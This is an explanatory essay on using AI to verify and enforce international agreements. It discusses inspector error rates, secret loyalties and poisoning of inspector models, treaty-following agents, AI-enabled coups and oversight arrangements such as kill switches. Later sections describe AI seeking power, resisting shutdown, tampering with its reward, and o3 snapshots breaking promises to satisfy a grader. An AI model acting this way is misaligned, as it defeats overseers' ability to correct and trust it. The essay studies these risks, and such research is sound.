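Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that AI review of secret data was one to four years away, and they rated its feasibility as medium. They thought whistleblower programmes and interviews could start within a year, while many technical methods would take longer. They also thought states could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

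Some checks don't require access to secrets. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a group of 128 chips helping to train a large model in the usual way must exchange about 131 gigabytes a second with other groups. The same chips need about 85 kilobytes a second to answer users' questions, roughly 1.5 million times less. Inspectors could therefore hinder training by requiring slow connections between groups, and monitor those connections with cameras without reading any code. Even if a cheater reduced the training traffic 10,000-fold, a limit of one megabit a second would still make training about 100 times slower.

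But a slow cable can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. If a treaty allows large models that pass certain safety tests, somebody has to examine the models, and an AI inspector would be most useful for that task.

### Ten false alarms for every two violations

Suppose an AI inspector checks 1,000 sites, two of which are violating the treaty. It catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. On average, it will raise 1.9 true alarms and about 10 false ones (998 × 0.01), so only about 16% of its alarms will be real.

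The inspector is working as designed, but violations are so rare that even a small error rate on compliant sites produces more false alarms than real ones. For 95% of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, testers would need about 30,000 compliant cases with no false alarms.

Automatic penalties would therefore be a serious mistake. If the errors are independent, a state with 500 compliant sites has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in each round. If any alarm triggers sanctions, the state will almost certainly be sanctioned whether or not it cheats, so the threat no longer gives it a reason to comply. The detection threshold in the restraint game rests on the assumption that only cheaters are caught, which is false for this inspector.

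A second inspector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates, and an alarm counts only when both inspectors raise it. The expected number of false alarms falls from 10 to 0.1, and about 95% of the remaining alarms are real, but the pair catches only 90% of violations, down from 95%. If the second inspector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, five remain and only about a quarter of the confirmed alarms are real. Running the same model twice could be even worse, because it would tend to misread the same records in the same way.

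An inspector also doesn't need to be as sensitive if a violation takes many separate acts. Scher and Thiergart make this point about software that screens requests to an AI model for forbidden uses. If each forbidden request has a 5% chance of detection, someone who makes 100 has a 99% chance of being caught at least once. The states could then set the alarm to go off only on very strong evidence, which would reduce false alarms.

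Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear findings in stages. The inspecting state would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspect site more closely, and only later demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could ask for a temporary shutdown. For a related system that checks public institutions, Forethought proposes a right of rebuttal that lets the accused give the AI more confidential data. A treaty could include this as an early step, because the secrets would stay inside the sealed computer.

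The steps after the AI's check expose more information. If humans investigate every alarm, about ten compliant sites may have to open their files in each round. The inspecting state might prefer an oversensitive AI inspector, since each false alarm would let it see a compliant site's files. The states should therefore agree on the alarm threshold before either knows which sites it will affect.

### Whose inspector?

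If A builds the inspector, B has to worry that it has a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one party against the others who rely on it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises work by Kwon and colleagues on how such loyalties can vary. Some would need a narrow trigger, while others would let the model judge when and how to help the party it serves. For example, a disloyal inspector might pass every plant whose records contained a certain serial number and inspect all other plants correctly.

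States can protect their secrets largely by controlling what comes out of the sealed computer that runs the AI inspector. If the hardware is sound and the only possible answers are "kept", "broken" and "not enough evidence", even a disloyal inspector can leak very little. But it can still give the wrong answer, so the states can trust the verdict only if they trust the inspector.

One way to test an AI inspector for bias is to give it the same evidence twice, with the names of the two states swapped. A fair inspector should reach the same verdict both times. This would expose a crude bias but probably not a loyalty with a secret trigger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that testers who could only question a model mostly missed a planted loyalty. They did somewhat better when they knew whom it served, and had more success checking the training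 data.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that the number of people or groups an AI might secretly serve is small enough to search. For a treaty between two rival states, the list is short because the obvious candidates are the states themselves. Researchers could also look inside the model for signs that it treats either state specially. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that ordinary knowledge about a country may be hard to distinguish from loyalty to it, and that a loyalty with a narrow trigger may leave little trace.

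The two states could build the inspector together. In the Chinese warhead scheme, both sides would run the simulations, train the network and seal the finished program. That is practical for a small network whose training data come from a simulation. A general-purpose model learns from far more text than any team could read, and a saboteur may need to tamper with very little of it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety filter. Joint construction therefore doesn't prove that neither state sabotaged the inspector.

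Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would let each state test its own copy for as long as it liked. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that attackers can use an open model to prepare inputs that fool it. A cheating state could privately try thousands of versions of its false records, then submit one that the model accepts. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details of a verification system to scrutiny and keeping others secret, but someone would again have to supply the secret part.

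Repeatable training would help states check that the inspector came from its published recipe. If they record the data, code and random choices, each state can repeat the training and check that it gets the same weights. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar check for the secret models that states train for themselves, which would need a data centre that both sides trust. A shared inspector is easier to check, because its recipe isn't secret and each state can use its own data centre. A match proves that nobody altered the model after training, but if the recipe contains poisoned data, both states will reproduce the same compromised inspector.

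The remaining option is for each state to bring its own AI inspector. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* says that hidden loyalties would probably differ between AI companies, so one company's model could check another's. But the inspectors may disagree. If both must agree to raise an alarm, state A's inspector can protect A by always refusing, and if one is enough, state B's inspector can accuse A whenever B wants. A disagreement should therefore lead the states to gather more evidence or bring in a third inspector before reaching a verdict. Even when the inspectors agree, both may be wrong, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

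The inspectors would also need a computer, and the states may not trust each other's chips. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts that, despite decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. Each was willing to rely on its own chips. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips to compare them with their published design, or running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers. Tampering would show up as differing results unless the suppliers had coordinated it.

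States have usually preferred to check each other directly. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms between two parties, the parties inspected each other without an outside body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, follows this practice. It creates a joint technical body but also lets the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and it requires the joint body to give both countries all the information it receives. This spares each country from having to trust the other's inspectors, but it also lets the other's analysts see whatever the inspections collect.

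## Should an AI enforce agreements, and who would control it?

Even with a perfect AI inspector, governments would still have to act on its findings, and they may hesitate when the cheat is an ally, a large customer or a nuclear power. In the restraint game, a penalty that left an exposed cheat with a payoff of −5 reduced the required chance of detection to 20%, but only if the penalty always followed. If governments impose it with probability q and otherwise go back to racing, the required chance of detection is 1/(2 + 3q), which is 50% if they never punish anyone and about 29% if they punish half the time. An AI that reliably imposed the penalty would bring it back to 20%.

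### From advice to force

An AI could have a much smaller role than imposing penalties. The table uses the example of a treaty that limits how much of a dangerous pathogen any facility may grow.

| What the AI does | Example | What changes at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Tells a government what the treaty allows | Bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it |
| Detects | Reports that a plant has probably exceeded the limit | A wrong verdict can damage a state's reputation or start a crisis |
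| Recommends sanctions | Proposes a six-month ban on exports of laboratory equipment to the state | The AI must judge how much hardship a breach deserves |
| Imposes sanctions | Blocks the shipments or disables the plant | An error takes effect before anyone can correct it |

To recommend sanctions, an AI has to go beyond facts, such as whether a plant grew eleven litres, and judge how much a country's people should suffer for a violation. That judgment depends on values, and the treaty may give little guidance on it. Officials who rarely reject the AI's recommendations may also start approving them by habit, so that the AI in effect decides.

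An AI needs power over a state to impose sanctions on it. It would have to control ports or banks to block trade. To disable a weapons plant defended by an army, it would have to be able to defeat that army.

Errors also make the treaty less attractive. Suppose the AI wrongly punishes a compliant state with probability f, leaving it with a payoff of −5. Complying is then worth 3 − 8f on average. If f is above 25%, both states would do better in an open race, where each gets 1. A state with hundreds of sites could easily face a higher risk than that if every alarm triggered a penalty.

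### Agents that won't break a treaty

States could enforce agreements on themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that they build AI agents that obey orders unless an order would breach a designated treaty. If a general told such an agent to ship a banned weapon, it would refuse. The refusal would prevent the breach, so other states wouldn't have to punish it and no central authority would need an army.

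A state could still give an order that violates a treaty to human staff, or to an AI agent not restricted to following it. If 90% of its forces were treaty-following machines, it could break the treaty with the other 10%. Treaty-following agents might also find loopholes, or two states' agents might read the same clause differently. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having the agents apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up a special tribunal.

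Each state would also need proof that the other's agents have the restriction. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that states and companies act only through agents. A party that can't show its agents will comply will therefore struggle to find anyone willing to sign an agreement with it.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which two countries align all their military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots with a treaty. Forethought argues that this would be possible in principle if researchers could understand an AI's weights well enough to verify its goals. Nobody can do that yet for a large model.

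### How an enforcer could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that competently pursues almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They are mainly concerned with whether such an institution is feasible, not whether anyone is likely to build one. It could work like this:

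1. The founders teach an AI the rule and discuss a wide range of difficult cases with it. The AI can then preserve much more of what they meant than a written text could.
2. They store exact copies of the AI in many places, and repair or replace any copy that suffers damage.
3. When a difficult new case comes up, the institution starts the original AI afresh and asks it for a ruling.
4. Other AI systems carry out the rulings and learn on the job. The institution often resets them, and copies that have learned less check their work.
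5. Loyal AI systems do all the essential jobs, from generating power to commanding the army, so the institution doesn't depend on anyone who might rebel.

Storing the rule reliably is the easy part. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted before the next repair, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million, and with five, about once in 100 million. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with less storage.

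To interpret the rule, the institution can brief several copies of the original AI, giving each the evidence in a different order. If their rulings differ, the order has influenced them, and the copies can discuss the case before they vote. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

Past regimes fell because of invasions, succession struggles, new technologies and rebellions. Nazi Germany, for example, fell to invasion after 12 years. An institution that dominated the world would face no foreign invaders, its AI systems wouldn't age, and it could survive most natural disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten civilization mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, but machines could run on nuclear power.

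The institution could also afford to watch everybody. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that hardware able to run a human-level AI cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, so having an AI watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. That is far too much to spend on every person, but a hundredfold fall in the price of computing would bring it below $900. Historically, the price has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

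The argument rests on three assumptions:

- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.
- Developers can solve a limited version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban its competitors. An AI enforcing a weapons ban would have to stop flagrant breaches and seldom disturb ordinary life, but it needn't decide every borderline case as its founders would.
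- The institution already has uncontested military and economic power, and wants to keep it.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for a treaty between rivals, because they would have to agree to create a power greater than either of them.

### Can an AI keep its values while it learns?

The main technical objection is that experience may change what an AI values. People seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AI may do the same. An enforcer that studied biology for decades could gradually change its idea of what counts as a weapon. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because it only repairs damaged data, and this change would come from normal learning.

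Finnveden and colleagues answer that the stored original hasn't had those experiences, so the institution can use it to check the AI systems that have. Voting among copies corrects for random changes. If nine copies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. Voting doesn't help if the same argument misleads every copy. In that case, the institution could keep its AI systems away from the argument and accept a decision that is safe but not ideal. It could even halt philosophy, or all technological progress, to prevent unfamiliar cases from coming up.

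This is a good answer to whether stability is possible, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants a good enforcer, because an AI controlling dangerous technologies has to judge new inventions. It would have to either accept some risk that its values would change or stop the inventions. *AGI and Lock-in* also notes that resetting and testing AI systems in this way might seriously wrong them if they are sentient.

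Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years, so its values wouldn't last forever. But a mistaken rule could do enormous harm in far less time.

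### Credible promises and permanent mistakes

A durable enforcer would help with one of the most common obstacles to peace. Suppose state A is stronger today, but state B will be stronger in ten years. B promises not to exploit its future advantage, but A can't enforce that promise and may attack while it is still stronger. If the two states jointly built an AI and gave it enough military power, it could make B keep its promise. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with very different values could use the same method to enforce a compromise.

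The same durability could preserve a mistake. Suppose the founders ban all self-copying machines because some could become weapons, and fifty years later doctors want to use microscopic ones to clear blocked arteries. Human officials might reinterpret the ban or quietly stop applying it. An AI faithful to the founders' intentions would allow the treatment only if they had foreseen something like it or left a way to amend the rule.

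Finnveden and colleagues think an institution might be able to resist all sources of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. That would be much better than a fixed rule, but the approved sources need protection too. Forethought expects that most future minds will be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. If those systems could vote, a ruler who made enough of them could win every election without fraud.

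### The race to threaten first

Technology that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Forethought warns that this could start a race to extort concessions by credibly threatening harm. Today, a leader who threatens war over a fishing ground can back down, and the other side knows it. If the leader hands the decision to an AI that nobody can call off, the threat becomes much easier to believe.

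Suppose two states are in a dispute, and each can commit to fighting unless the other gives way. If neither commits, they compromise and get 3 each. If only one commits, it gets 5, and the other gives way and gets 1. If both commit, they fight, and each gets −20. A state that visibly commits first will get its way, because its rival would rather have 1 than −20. Both therefore have a reason to hurry, and each may commit before it learns that the other has done the same.

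If neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 2/23 (about 9%), and neither would gain by committing more or less often. Both commit, and so go to war, in about 0.8% of disputes, which gives a 53% chance of at least one war over 100 disputes.

A state could protect itself by committing never to give in to threats. This would work if its rival found out in time, but otherwise it would make war certain. It would be safer for states to build enforcement AIs that accept a commitment only if every state it is aimed at has signed it. Such AIs could enforce treaties but not ultimatums. A state could still build a separate machine to carry out its threats, so the treaty would have to ban such machines too.

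### When the AI is obedient and its controller is the danger

An enforcement AI with no misaligned aims or hidden loyalties would still be dangerous if it perfectly obeyed somebody who wanted to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fire, officials to collect taxes and engineers to run the power grid, and these people can refuse. Suppose a coup requires 20 commanders, each of whom independently has an 80% chance of obeying an illegal order. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If obedient machines replaced 18 of them, the chance would rise to 64%.

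*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways this could happen. Heads of government or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI project could secretly build that loyalty into systems that other people use, including military robots. Or a few insiders could have sole access to superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and use it to gain power until they were ready to seize control.

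An AI built to enforce treaties would be especially useful to such a group, because it would already have surveillance data, weapons and a lawful reason to use them. The regime installed by a coup could also last much longer than the person who led it. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely, then putting copies of it in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the army and police.

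The coups report proposes that AI developers make and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their strongest systems with several independent groups. It also proposes that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

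Using several suppliers is one of the stronger measures, because a conspirator would have to compromise several systems instead of one. Sharing access is harder to judge, because it prevents a monopoly but also gives more people capabilities that could help them make weapons. Giving access to courts, legislatures and opposition parties would pose less risk of this than public release. Rules against coups help only if the AI can recognise a coup. That may be difficult in a constitutional crisis, when both sides claim to be defending the law, or if a ruler changes the law first.

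### Unable to act, or impossible to stop

The people who control an enforcement AI may be unable to use it when they need it, or nobody may be able to stop it when it goes wrong. Guarding against one failure often makes the other more likely.

| Arrangement | Why it might fail to act | Why it might be impossible to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One state | It ignores breaches by itself and its friends | It turns the AI on its opponents |
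| Several states with vetoes | One of them protects itself or an ally | One of them vetoes the shutdown |
| An international body with majority voting | Powerful states refuse to join | A majority uses the AI against the rest |
| A sunset clause (a fixed expiry date) | Authority runs out during a crisis | The controller uses the term to secure the next one |
| Appeal to human judges | A cheat appeals until its weapon is ready | The judges see only the evidence the AI gives them |

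A single state could act fastest, but its rivals would have the most to fear. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that rapid AI progress could turn the first AGI project into a de facto world government. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a single state or a global democracy. It reasons that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while including all 8 billion adds a further factor of less than 100. This is a good argument against a dictator but a weaker one for leaving out most of the world, because the excluded billions would still live under an enforcer they hadn't chosen.

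Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan for such a coalition, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The plan is for building AGI but also covers enforcement. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Major decisions, including those about enforcement, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

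These rules would stop the United States from acting alone on major decisions, but they would also let it block any vote to enforce the agreement against itself. The two-thirds threshold could also become a weaker check, because companies could buy some of the 23% of shares set aside for later members but would get no votes. If they bought all 23% and the vote count excluded those shares, the American share of the vote would rise to 67.5%, just over two-thirds, and only the rule about founding members would stop the United States from deciding alone.

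The plan therefore adds physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founding members would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. But if any member could use a kill switch alone, a member caught cheating could switch off the enforcing AI. Barring accused members from using the switch would solve this, but the United States would probably reject that rule.

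Requiring six of nine members to agree looks like a good compromise in theory if each member has a 90% chance of supporting a justified penalty and a 20% chance of supporting an unjustified one.

| Members who must agree | Chance of approving a justified penalty | Chance of approving an unjustified penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Almost 100% | 87% |
| Six | 99% | 0.3% |
| All nine | 39% | Less than one in a million |

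These figures apply only if the members judge independently. If they all rely on the same AI's report, or fear the same powerful ally, six votes may be worth little more than one.

A body open to every country would have more legitimacy, but the strongest states would probably demand vetoes. In a research note on the United Nations Charter, van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude that the veto for permanent members of the Security Council was probably close to inevitable. An AI under the Council's control could not punish any of the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons.

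Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes Intelsat's rule for breaking deadlocks. At first, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without European votes. A similar rule could stop a minority from blocking a penalty forever, though 60 days might be long enough to finish a weapon.

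An expiry date seems the simplest protection against a permanent mistake, because by the time an agreement expired, people would have had more time to think and would have better AI to help them. Goertzel gave his AI Nanny 200 years, but Forethought's plan calls for a permanent settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Expiry dates would matter even more under another proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Once AI passed certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and gather other countries to draft treaties. Treaties written that quickly would probably contain mistakes.

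But whoever holds power during the term can use it to prevent the term from ending. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, William MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who entrench themselves for a short time can use that time to entrench themselves for longer. This is harder if the AI's authority lapses unless members vote to renew it, because a leader who wants to keep it must then win their support, rather than just enough votes to block them from ending it.

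An appeal to human judges could correct individual errors without shutting down the whole system. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would restrict the development of superintelligence, includes a dispute-resolution process to reduce unnecessary protective actions. Delaying a penalty until the appeal ends would give a cheating state more time, but imposing it immediately could harm an innocent one. One solution is to let the AI impose only reversible penalties, such as freezing a payment or holding a shipment, and leave permanent ones to human judges. The judges would need their own investigators, because otherwise they would rely on information from the AI whose decision they were reviewing.

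## Why might an AI capable of the job be dangerous itself?

Kill switches, expiry dates and appeals to human judges work only if the AI lets people use them. It might not, even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose a coalition of governments builds an AI and tells it to minimize the chance of an engineered pandemic. The case for fearing that AI has five premises:

1. The job takes planning, persuasion, surveillance or force on a world scale.
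2. The same abilities are enough to disempower humanity, so that people lose control of their future against their will.
3. Training may not give the AI the aims its developers intended.
4. With many of the aims it might have instead, the AI would do better with more power than people would willingly give it.
5. Nobody may be able to undo the result.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and assigned a probability to each of his premises. The five premises listed above apply to some proposals much more than to others.

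### How much power does the job need?

A mediator needs far less power than a guardian, as the pandemic example shows.

| Role | What the AI would do about pandemics | What it could do with the wrong aims |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Propose a treaty on laboratory inspections | Steer governments towards bad terms, which they can still reject |
| Inspector | Check laboratory records and report a verdict | Clear a weapons laboratory or accuse an innocent one |
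| AI with one task | Design germ-killing air systems and install them in public buildings worldwide | Build something harmful into the equipment |
| Enforcer | Close laboratories that break the treaty | Cripple a state's industry or defences |
| Guardian | Watch everyone able to make a pathogen, and stop them | Take control of the world |

The table lists the powers assigned to each AI, but an AI's abilities may go well beyond them. Governments would probably build a mediator from a general-purpose model, which might also be very good at hacking or biology. A mediator that advised every head of government could also have great influence, even if it commanded no soldiers. Giving the mediator a modest role helps only if it can't easily act outside that role.

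Useful and dangerous abilities overlap most for the guardian. An AI that can find every hidden laboratory can also find people hiding from it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring significant power when done at an advanced level: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A guardian would need to do most of these. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI with one task when he claims that no weak pivotal act exists.

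An AI that can do the job with everyone's help may not be able to do it against everyone's resistance. If 150 governments open their laboratories to an AI, it can police the laboratories without being able to defeat the governments' armies. But the governments become less able to resist as they hand over more of their own functions. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes a range of situations in which loss of control can start. At one extreme, an AI escapes from a secure laboratory and has to take nearly all its power for itself. At the other, people have already put AI in charge of companies, courts and armies before anything goes wrong. An AI serving as a guardian or an enforcer would start close to the second extreme.

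AI systems could also take power from people without any single system becoming dominant. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared this to how humans gained power over chimpanzees. Humans ended up with most of the power even though no individual human took over the world and humans never joined forces against chimpanzees. Thousands of AI inspectors and negotiators working for different governments could similarly leave people with little control, even while competing with each other. Carlsmith accepts that the analogy has many limitations. By the time such systems exist, people may also have other AI systems to defend them.

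### When the instruction is wrong

An AI that took the instruction "minimize the chance of an engineered pandemic" literally would have reason to kill everyone, because the chance is lowest if there are no people. If the developers add that it must not kill anyone, it could still close every biology department and confine anyone with the relevant training. If they also tell it to respect liberty, they have to specify how much liberty to give up to reduce the risk by one in a million.

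Developers usually train an AI on something they can measure, which creates another opportunity for error. A commenter under *Physics of RL*, a post about how training shapes AI systems, imagined an AI health coach rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and described three caricatured outcomes. The AI could seize control of its reward signal and set it to infinity, force the user to exercise endlessly on pain of death, or suggest helpful routines, as its makers intended. Similarly, if the pandemic AI's reward depended on how few outbreaks doctors reported, it could alter the figures, prevent doctors from reporting, or prevent outbreaks.

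Modern language models are less likely to take requests too literally. They are trained on enough human writing to recognize that someone asking for fewer pandemics doesn't want humanity to die out. But an AI can understand what people meant and still have learned to pursue something else.

### Aims that fit training but generalize badly

Reinforcement learning has an AI attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever leads to high scores, but different aims can produce the same high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Similarly, a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Neither mistake made a difference until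 conditions changed.

The pandemic AI might train on thousands of simulated plots that all begin in undeclared laboratories. It would get the same score whether it learned to prevent pandemics or just to close undeclared laboratories. If someone at a declared military laboratory then made a pathogen, only an AI that had learned to prevent pandemics would intervene.

The worst case may be an AI that learns to seek high scores from its grader, the process that evaluates its work. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeker and a well-aligned AI behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. Simply telling a model what the grader rewarded was unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or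 recognise that it is being tested.

The researchers used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of the same model further on invented documents written to look like news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy was taught that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other was taught the reverse. Both then did coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

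| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two copies' rates is more informative than either rate alone, because both copies broke their promise much less often than the early model did before reading any documents. The researchers suspect that the documents made both copies think more about honesty in general.

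They found the same trend when the choice was harmless, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, their preferences changed comparatively little. So training had made them more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general. The researchers also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

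A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a late snapshot of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about the models people use, because the o3 snapshots came from a run focused on capabilities, without safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on how developers train a model.

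As the pandemic AI gained power, preventing pandemics and pleasing the grader would become more different. During training, its overseers might know the truth about every simulated plot, so it could score well only by stopping the plots. Once in charge of the world's disease surveillance, the AI would supply the information its overseers used to judge it. A reward-seeker could then score well by hiding an outbreak. If its overseers stopped grading it, nobody could predict its behavior from how it had acted when graded.

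### Why might such an aim spread?

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). Identifying those pressures would help developers address the causes of misaligned traits. *Physics of RL*, for example, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

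The variety of practice tasks might matter. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, the AI can spend every attempt practicing a narrow trick for that task. If the developer spreads them evenly over 1,000 kinds, the AI can practice each trick only 100 times, but it can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader wants on all 100,000 attempts.

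The hypothesis that training on varied tasks favors reward-seeking comes from a simplified mathematical model. In the model, training strengthens either reasoning about the reward (reward-seeking) or skills specific to each task, depending on which earns more, and what the AI learns on one task partly carries over to similar ones. With enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is rare at first. This requires that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also treats reward-seeking and task-specific skills as separate, so getting better at a task doesn't help an AI that is also reward-seeking. The post calls this assumption probably unrealistic and suggests testing the predictions on small language models before taking the details seriously.

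If the prediction is right, it matters most for the guardian, which needs very varied training to deal with laboratories, armies and frightened governments. Such training would favor reward-seeking. An inspector that only compares purchase orders with production records could learn from a much narrower range of tasks. But varied training also strengthens useful general abilities. One commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic, too, carries over well between tasks, though it has nothing to do with pleasing a grader.

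Developers may also be able to make good traits spread. To test whether good behavior would carry over to situations outside the training, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and rewarded traits like truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Higher scores on alignment tests would not be enough to show this, because a model could also score higher by getting better at guessing what graders like.

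Current models mostly follow instructions in everyday use, though some deployed models have seriously misbehaved. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a milder and more common problem, in which AI systems routinely take unintended shortcuts to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. Redwood Research finds this misconduct still somewhat incoherent, and calls its own account of how it might lead to human disempowerment speculative.

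### Why would it seek power?

Omohundro and Bostrom both made the point that resources and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, which is called instrumental convergence. The pandemic AI could have a reason to resist a shutdown even if it didn't value its own survival. If it expects to prevent pandemics better than whatever replaces it, it will expect a shutdown to raise the number it was told to minimize. More sensors, computers and control over laboratories would lower that number.

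Being useful isn't enough to make power worth seeking, though. Carlsmith lists three further conditions:

- The AI plans ahead coherently and understands how power would help.
- It cares about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for the power to be useful.
- Its chances of success, and the likely penalties for failure, make the attempt worthwhile.

A person who wants coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to run for president first. An office worker might benefit from embezzling money, but security, the law and colleagues' opinions discourage it, so the company doesn't have to rely on the worker's good character alone.

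The same incentives could restrain an AI. Suppose the pandemic AI cares only about preventing a pandemic, and expects a 90% chance of success if it obeys its overseers. If it seizes control, the chance rises to 99%. If it tries and fails, its overseers shut it down and the chance falls to 50%. If q is the probability that it succeeds in seizing control, rebelling gives it a 0.99q + 0.5(1 − q) chance of preventing a pandemic, which is greater than 0.9 only if q is above about 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same AI could obey while it was weak and rebel once it was strong. A long record of good behavior in a minor role would not rule out a later rebellion.

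Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general mathematical framework. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do. We can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, one AI might value control of the world's banks more than control of its laboratories, and another might value it much less. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, as an AI guardian would by design.

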